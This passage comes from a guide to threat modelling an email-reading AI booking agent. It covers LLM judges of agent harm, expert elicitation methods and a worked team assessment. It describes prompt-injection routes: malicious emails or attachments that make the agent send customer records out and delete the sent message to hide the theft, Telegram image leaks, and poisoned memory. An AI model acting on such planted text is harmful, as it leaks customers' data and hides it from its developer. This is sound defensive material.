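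*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found that no model gave consistent results across three runs, although Gemini came close. Threat modelling results might vary more, because a description leaves more to interpretation than code does, but these studies can't confirm it.

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains that long runs are hard to repeat because each involves many choices in which chance plays a part. If each of L choices has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two runs match throughout is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and 100 choices, that limit is 37%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, might raise κ to 0.995 and the limit to 61%. Cutting the choices to ten, with κ still at 0.99, would raise the limit to 90%. Fixed rules and output formats reduce the number of choices, so they can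 do more for repeatability than a lower temperature. Two runs that take different paths can still end with the same report.

The same reasoning applies to Auspex. If the model describes a security boundary differently in the first step, every later prompt will contain the difference. A user can prevent this by correcting the description before going on.

### Three judges in close agreement

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, had language models rate the harm done by agents under attack. The scale runs from L0, no harm, to L6, a chain of increasingly severe harmful actions. Three models from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) separately rated 188 records of what agents had done. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91. Depending on the model, 86% to 97% of the ratings also matched those of a rule-based program written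 for the study.

Yet all three models under-rated every chain that the program had put at L6, giving each one L4, the level for harm that reaches another person or shared data. In these chains, the agent sends information to an outsider and then deletes something. For the booking agent, the equivalent would be a malicious email that makes it send out customer records and then delete the sent message, so that the developer is less likely to discover the theft.

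The sample had only three such chains, so even a serious error on them could barely affect the overall figures. The three models' matching L4 ratings even counted as agreement. On average, the models rated harm slightly too high, so they were not lenient in general.

One reason models from different companies can agree and still be wrong is that they learn from much of the same public text. If that text usually treats a leak as the main harm and a later deletion as a detail, all of them may learn to rate a leak followed by a deletion as a leak. Suppose each of three model judges is wrong about 10% of threats. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1% of threats. If half of each judge's errors come from something they all learned, all three will be wrong on at least 5%. Adding a fourth judge with the same training would not bring that below 5%.

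ASTRIDE is exposed to this problem because its three image-reading models all learned from the same set of about 1,200 automatically generated examples. Bandara and colleagues tracked the models' errors on examples of this kind during training. This can show whether a model has learned the labels, but not whether the labels omit a threat. If the labels do omit one, all three models are likely to miss it.

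The study's prompt seems a simpler explanation for the missed chains than training, which Owiredu-Ashley doesn't cite as a cause. All three models were told to score the "single worst outcome", which would lead them to rate the email and ignore what followed. Human raters with the same instructions might well have done the same.

The program's rating could also be the wrong one. An L6 chain must become more severe, but the study's table rates sending an email to an outsider at L4 and deleting a file or email at L3. By those ratings, the chain becomes less severe, and L4 is correct. The high alpha doesn't show which rating is correct, so somebody has to decide whether hiding a theft makes it worse.

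### Whether model advice helps people check threats

If a person must review the threats a model generates, another model might help. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a planned experiment on this and reports results from a pilot. In the pilot, 41 master's students were shown 20 threats to two common software tasks. Half the threats were real and half were invented. The students worked in four groups, with a data flow diagram, advice from ChatGPT-3.5, both or neither.

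| Material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Invented threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column follows from the other two. Students with advice from a language model accepted more real threats but also more invented ones. Those who had only the advice did barely better overall than those with no extra material, and those who had both kinds of extra material did little better than chance.

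Every student with access to the model took the first advice it gave. Most of them knew little about security, which may explain why they didn't question it. The advice was probably also biased towards accepting threats as realistic. In another pilot, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), ChatGPT rated invented threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. Newer models may give better advice, but people could still accept the first answer without checking it.

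*Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025) summarises the finished experiment and reports no benefit from providing some extra material, and none from adding more. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, so a small benefit is still possible.

A related experiment suggests that people are poor judges of what helps them. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 98 students in two countries. Students found data flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between parts of a system. But when students had both kinds of diagram, the data flow diagrams had no significant effect on how well they recognised real threats. This is a reason to be cautious about the Auspex experts' view that the tool improved their work, since nobody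 measured whether their threat models got better.

### Weighing speed against review

The case for automation is strongest for a team that would otherwise have no threat model. Crossman and colleagues say that manual threat modelling takes weeks or months, whereas Auspex takes minutes. A uniform format also makes it easier to compare threat models of different systems. People working by hand also miss many threats, as in the newspaper publishing study, where student teams with a catalogue to consult still missed most of the applicable ones.

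The comparison of minutes with months leaves out the time needed for review. On average, each Auspex expert had to read 31 threats and reject 11 of them, a modest task for someone who has already modelled the system but a harder one for a beginner. Crossman and colleagues suggest that Auspex gives even people unfamiliar with threat modelling a reliable starting point, but their evaluation can't support this because every judge was an expert on the system in question. The students in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, who were mostly beginners, accepted roughly half to three quarters of the invented threats when they had a model's advice. Beginners may therefore be both the people who gain most from an automated threat model and the least able to correct it.

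Human review is also better at removing false threats than at finding missing ones, because reviewers start with what is on the list. For the booking agent, a false threat might take the developer an hour to check, while missing a real one could compromise customers' privacy. A language model may well suggest the leak through a Telegram image, which few developers would think of. But if the diagram leaves out the payment program, the model is much less likely to suggest that a wrong cancellation could trigger refunds, and the developer may also overlook this while checking a long, plausible list of other threats.

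## How a team can manage expertise and subjectivity

Two or three people who work separately and then compare notes are more likely to notice what a single list leaves out, as long as they all assess the same system against the same attackers. No study has tested the procedure below as a whole. Some steps are based on experiments in other fields, and others on official guidance or practitioners' advice.

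In this invented example, a team applies the steps to the booking deployment. Clara is the developer who owns the platform. She hires Asha, a security tester who has used MATRA before, and Ben, who builds AI agents, to help for a few days. Clara has turned on the sandbox, but the agent still reads customers' email and can write to the live database.

### Agree on what to assess

The team starts by writing down what it has to decide. NIST asks for the purpose of an assessment to include "the decisions the assessment is intended to support". Clara must decide whether the agent can keep reading customer email while it has write access, and which controls it needs. Before anyone rates the risks, she also decides to reduce any that score 6 or more on MATRA's scale and to accept any that score 4 or less until the next review. If she waited until the ratings were in, she might change these thresholds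 to avoid an expensive control.

A team can have everyone work from the same diagram, settings and version numbers. The evidence for doing this is indirect but fairly good. In the AgentStripes study, panels of language models agreed much more often when they had seen the same files.

A team can also write down its assumptions, which NIST says makes results easier to reproduce. NIST points out that analysts may assume anything from the worst case to the best. Clara's team, for example, agrees to rate impact by the average cost of an incident and to rate likelihood over the next 12 months.

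The label "malicious customer" could mean a bored teenager or a security consultant with a grudge, so the team also needs a standard description of each attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers who assess how criminals might misuse AI models often leave such assumptions unstated. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes before any test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Clara's team fills them in as follows:

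| Attribute | Malicious customer |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can copy a published prompt injection but not invent one |
| Prior knowledge | Knows the booking site only as a user |
| Organisation | Works alone |
| Infrastructure | Has an email account and a cheap web server |
| Money | Will spend up to $500 |
| Time | Will keep trying for a month |

Zhang designed the attributes for weapons and cyberattack risks, and nobody has tested whether they make analysts agree more. The attributes do at least give Asha and Ben the same person to think about. The team also keeps accidents on its list, as MATRA requires for an agent that acts without confirmation.

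### Choose people for what they know

The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against relying on a "Hero Threat Modeler". It states that threat modelling "does not depend on one's innate ability or unique mindset" and recommends a diverse team that includes subject matter experts. This advice comes from practitioners' experience, and the evidence supports only part of it. Anyone may be able to take part, but in the control tower experiment, security experts with a catalogue did much better than non-experts with one.

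Seniority is a poor way to choose among people who already know the subject. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurable events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, then compared the predictions with what happened. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated meaningfully with accuracy. But 55 of the 76 had given expert advice on the reef before, so the result is weak evidence about people with no relevant knowledge.

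A team should therefore look for people who know different things. Asha covers security and the method, Ben covers language models and agents, and Clara covers the business. None of them knows data protection law, which affects what a leak would cost. They note this gap instead of treating Clara's guess about the law as expert opinion.

### List threats alone, then merge

Each person starts by listing threats alone, so that whoever speaks first can't steer the rest. In the hospital study, a second team working separately found many failures that the first had missed. No experiment has compared this with having the same people list threats together, so the case for starting alone is reasonable but unproven.

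Clara's team produces 11 entries:

| Asha | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious email makes the agent email customer records to an outsider | Hidden text in a customer's attachment makes the agent email records out | The agent cancels paid bookings and the payment program refunds them |
| Someone steals the database password and uses it without the agent | Records leak to a malicious customer through an image address in Telegram | A heavy query takes the platform down |
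| An update to the email plugin contains harmful code | The agent stores a customer's malicious instruction in memory and follows it later | The agent quotes an out-of-date price |
| A customer's email triggers a query that exhausts the database | The agent writes a wrong command and cancels the wrong bookings | |

Before comparing lists, the team writes a rule for matching entries. Two entries are the same threat if they have the same source, route and harm. If only the route differs, they are separate routes within one scenario. The team also needs to agree on how specific the entries should be. NIST notes that analysts can describe a threat as generally as "phishing" or as specifically as an attack on a named system.

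Under this rule, the two entries about emailing records match, and the Telegram image becomes another route in the same scenario. The two entries about wrong cancellations also match. The team keeps Clara's wording because it includes the refunds, which Ben had not known about. Clara's "heavy query" entry doesn't include a source, so Asha asks what she meant. Clara had a malicious customer in mind, so her entry matches Asha's.

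The 11 entries describe eight distinct threats in seven scenarios. Five of the eight were on only one person's list. If the team also wants a list from a language model, it should merge that list now, when it can no longer influence which threats people think of.

The evidence for a written rule is weak. Usability researchers have shown that people disagree about which problems match, but not that a rule resolves the disagreement. The nearest published example of the whole step is the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the method but did not test it. Participants privately submitted issues, scored the combined list anonymously, discussed it and scored it again.

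### Rate separately against examples

Each analyst now rates the seven scenarios alone, using levels with fixed meanings. Low likelihood means a chance of under 10% in 12 months, Moderate 10–50% and High over 50%. For attacks, analysts assume that a customer makes ten attempts, because nobody on the team can estimate whether any customer will try. Low impact means a cost under $1,000, Moderate $1,000–$20,000 and High over $20,000. Each level also has an example, such as last year's half-day outage for Moderate impact, which cost $2,500.

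The eight payment raters agreed closely with one another when using a detailed rubric, so anchored rating levels look promising, although nobody has tested their effect separately. Each rating also needs a reason, which NIST suggests giving in the form "this value is high because of the following reasons".

To save time, the team rates each scenario's likelihood as a whole, without drawing an attack tree, and multiplies it by impact:

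| Scenario | Asha | Ben | Clara | Score from middle ratings | Could one step change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer steals records | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 9 | No |
| Wrong cancellations and refunds | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Heavy query | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Harmful plugin update | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | Yes |
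| Stolen database password | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Instruction stored in memory | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Out-of-date price | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | No |

### Find the ratings that could change the decision

The last two columns are a sensitivity check. The team takes the median of the three likelihood ratings and the median of the three impact ratings. It then moves one median at a time by one step and checks whether the score crosses Clara's line between 4 and 6. Only four of the twelve single steps in MATRA's final matrix cross that line.

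The theft of records requires action at both Clara's 6 and the others' 9, and it still does after any one-step change to the middle ratings. It therefore needs no further debate, and she can order the controls immediately. The out-of-date price likewise stays acceptable despite such differences.

Five scenarios are sensitive to a single step, including two on which everyone agreed. A team that discussed only its disagreements would have missed those two, but both are easy to settle. Clara checks the settings and finds that the database accepts connections only from her workstation and the platform's server, so a stolen password is of little use elsewhere. She then sets a time limit on the heavy query, which is quicker than arguing about the rating. Van hamme and colleagues suggest this control for the same threat.

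The check changes one rating at a time, so it would miss a case where likelihood and impact are both one step too low. If both ratings for the out-of-date price were one step higher, it would score 6. The check also can't reveal a threat that nobody listed. No study has measured whether such checks lead to better security decisions, but the arithmetic shows where a disagreement matters.

### Discuss, then rate again

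The three remaining scenarios are wrong cancellations, the plugin update and the instruction stored in memory. Researchers have developed several methods for combining expert opinions on questions like these.

In a Delphi study, people answer privately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually without meeting. The 2015 review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* identifies reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods. But people who never talk may not discover that they understood the question differently.

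The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, adds a conversation. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how it works:

1. Each person researches the question and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on their best guess.
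2. An analyst converts the ranges to a common level of confidence and shows them to the group under code names.
3. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences, for example by asking what could make the value very high. The group doesn't try to reach consensus.
4. Everyone privately estimates again, and the analyst averages the results.

Suppose Ben expects 3 harmful commands in every 100 bulk changes to the database, with a plausible range of 1 to 6, and is 60% sure of that range. In the second step, the analyst converts the range to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from 3 to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 3 − 2 × 80/60, or about 0.3, and the upper end becomes 3 + 3 × 80/60, or 7. Asha's best guess is 0.4 in 100. With about 20 bulk changes a year, her estimate implies an 8% chance of at least one harmful command, which is Low, and Ben's implies 46%, which is Moderate.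 But Ben's widened range includes Asha's guess, so they disagree less than their ratings suggest.

The reef study tested the IDEA protocol. Averaging helped even before the discussion. The typical person had an error score of 0.042 and the typical group 0.032, where lower is better. After discussion, the typical group's score fell to 0.027. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate. Groups benefited less consistently, since only about half of the changes to their combined estimates were improvements. The study had no control group, so some people might have improved simply because they had a second chance to think.

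Discussion can greatly reduce the error in a group's mean estimate. One group estimated the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish in a two-minute survey of one reef. Its mean estimate fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. Only three people changed their answers. In the first round, all but one person had estimated 0.50 or less, so a single answer caused most of the error. Hemming and colleagues usually attribute very large improvements on this question to the removal of ambiguous wording. A misunderstanding like that would distort the mean even more in a team of three.

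The protocol takes time. The reef exercise lasted five weeks, and 18 of the 76 participants dropped out after the first round. The practical guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the estimates, and recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people. Groups of five to nine did as well on the reef questions as all 58 remaining participants combined, so a small team loses less than one might expect, although the study did not test groups as small as three.

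Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well. Each expert answers the real questions and about ten test questions from their own field, as Cooke and Colson describe in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (2015). The organiser knows the answers to the test questions or will learn them later. Experts score well by giving narrow ranges that contain the true values as often as they should.

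Such testing seems worthwhile, because Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. Their *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison favours performance weighting, because it used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When the researchers set the weights on some questions and judged the result on the rest, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33.

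The main difficulty is finding good test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) note that barriers to using performance measures remain despite strong interest in validating expert judgement. A team assessing an agent can write its own questions. Before Asha tries ten hidden instructions on the booking agent, all three analysts could predict how often each will work. The results would show whose predictions about such instructions deserve more weight, but they would not show who best predicts how customers behave.

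Clara's team uses the parts of IDEA that it has the resources for: private ratings, a discussion without forced consensus, and a second round of private ratings. The guide advises against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day, and the team stays within that limit by rating seven scenarios twice, for a total of 14 ratings. All of these methods are designed for numerical estimates, so the evidence that they improve ratings such as Low and High is indirect.

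The discussion resolves one disagreement. Asha had rated the impact of wrong cancellations as Moderate because she was thinking only of restoring the database from a backup. Clara explains that the payment program sends refunds within minutes and that a bad command could easily cost more than $20,000. Asha and Ben change their ratings to High. With impact at High, the decision depends on likelihood, because Low gives a score of 3 and Moderate gives 6.

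### Test what is still uncertain

Clara can pay for only two days of red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find out which attacks work. She spends them on ratings that a test can inform and that could change a decision.

The wrong cancellation involves no attacker, so the team tests the agent with ordinary requests. Ben copies the database and collects 300 typical requests for bulk changes. The agent writes a harmful command for six of them. The 95% interval for the true error rate is about 0.74% to 4.3%. If errors are independent, this implies a 14% to 58% chance of at least one harmful command in 20 requests. This range rules out a Low rating, so the risk scores at least 6 and Clara must act.

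A favourable result would have been harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 10%, the team would need about 570 requests in a row without a harmful command.

To test the instruction stored in memory, Asha writes three malicious emails and sends each one 20 times. The agent never follows the instruction later. If the 60 attempts are independent, the success rate for these emails is probably below 4.9%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts could still be as high as 39%, so the test can't separate Low from Moderate. It does count against Ben's rating of High, and he lowers it.

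Asha's result is weaker evidence than Ben's, even though all 60 of her test attacks failed. Clara's requests this year will probably resemble the ones Ben collected, so his error rate should carry over. But an attacker chooses the wording, and will drop emails that don't work and look for ones that do. One successful attack would confirm that a route exists, but the 60 failures show only that three emails did not work on one version of the agent. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

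Tests are also little help with the plugin. Asha can read the current code, but not an update that its author hasn't written yet.

### Record reasons and dissent

Asha still rates the plugin risk 6 and points to postmark-mcp, a package that its own publisher made malicious. Ben and Clara rate it 3 because the plugin's author has maintained it openly for years. As the owner, Clara makes the decision and records Asha's objection next to it.

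| Scenario | Score before new controls | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer steals records | 9 | Restrict email recipients, filter the agent's output and try both routes again | Every analyst's score required action |
| Wrong cancellations and refunds | 6 | Give the agent read-only access; Clara runs any changes herself | 6 harmful commands in 300 requests |
| Heavy query | 4 | Limit query time | Cheaper than settling the rating |
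| Instruction stored in memory | 4 | Accept for three months | No success in 60 attempts, but only three emails tried |
| Harmful plugin update | 3 | Stay on the version Asha has read | Asha dissents: she scores it 6 and wants the plugin to run under a separate account |
| Stolen database password | 3 | Accept | The database refuses other machines |
| Out-of-date price | 2 | Accept | The cost stays under $1,000 |

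The full record also includes the diagram, the version numbers, the attacker description, the original lists, the ratings before and after discussion, and a note that the team lacked legal expertise. NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", and readers can use the original ratings to judge how imprecise this assessment is.

The case for recording dissent rests mostly on reasoning. If the plugin's author does add harmful code, Clara can see from the record that Asha predicted it and why, and can trust Asha more on similar questions. Nobody could learn this from a record of only the final 3. The next analyst can also use a recorded objection to decide where to look first.

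### When to redo the threat model

NIST tells organisations to decide how long an assessment remains useful, and notes that an assessment of a particular control may be useful only until the product's next release. That would be a very short time for some agent projects in OWASP's survey, which VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* dates to April 2026. The fastest pace Help Net Security reports from the survey is one release every eight hours. At that pace, a project would publish about 105 versions during an exercise as long as the reef study.

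People can't redo a threat model that often, so the team needs to decide which changes matter. Clara's team uses these triggers:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new tool, plugin or integration | The diagram, and the routes in every scenario that the tool could affect |
| A new language model or new standing instructions | The tests, and any likelihood rating that relied on them |
| A wider permission or a removed approval step | The impact ratings, and any risk accepted because the agent lacked that power |
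| A new memory or source of documents | The routes by which hostile text can reach the agent, including delayed ones |
| An incident, or a newly published attack | The affected scenarios, then a search for similar ones |
| Three months without any of these | The accepted risks and the assumptions |

For routine updates, the team can rerun its tests automatically. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* helps teams turn known attacks on an agent into tests they can repeat after changing its prompts, model, tools, memory or approval steps. Clara could include Ben's 300 requests and Asha's emails, so that she finds out quickly if a control stops working. But these tests cover only threats someone has already thought of, so the team still needs to review the agent when it gets a new tool, even if every test passes.

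The team need not repeat the whole assessment after every trigger. NIST describes targeted assessments that answer one specific question, such as how a newly discovered threat affects earlier ratings. If Clara lets the agent issue refunds, the team should revisit the cancellation and memory scenarios that day, but the stolen password scenario can probably wait.

### A lighter version for a team without specialists

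A developer who can't hire Asha and Ben can still keep the parts of the procedure that cost little. The following version takes two short sessions and an afternoon of testing:

1. Write down the decision, the version numbers, the attackers and the line above which a risk is unacceptable. Draw every program that uses the agent's data, including those the agent never touches directly.
2. List threats by taking each asset in turn and asking what would happen if somebody stole it, changed it or made it unavailable. A few days later, without looking at the first list, follow three everyday tasks from beginning to end and list what could go wrong. Then merge the lists.
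3. Check one current catalogue, and ask a language model for anything missing. Doing this last keeps the catalogue from replacing the developer's own knowledge of the business.
4. Skip the detailed scores. Mark each threat as "must fix", "can accept" or "don't know", and write one sentence saying why.
5. Remove permissions that the agent can do without, before trying to settle the "don't know" entries. OWASP's guide *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published in November 2026, covers access controls and testing for single agents.
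6. Put an invented customer in a copy of the database and try to make the agent send that record out through every channel it has.
7. Ask one outsider to spend an hour on the diagram and the assumptions. A friend who runs a different kind of business may be enough to question whether the plugin's author deserves trust.

This version replaces a second analyst with a second session, which is a poor substitute because the developer will have the same gaps in knowledge both times, even if they forget different things on different days. NIST advises approaching the problem from more than one starting point, which supports changing the method between sessions, though no study shows how many extra threats this change finds.

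The team must state these weaknesses in the written threat model, where readers will see them. It should disclose that one person made every judgement and name the subjects that person doesn't know well. It should identify the catalogue and language model used, list the threats that came only from them, and list the assumptions that nobody checked. It should describe the attacks tried and report any failure to break in without calling the agent secure. Because there was no independent list, it should also state that the number of missing threats is unknown. A customer or auditor can then decide whether to rely on the result or pay for a specialist, and in which subject.
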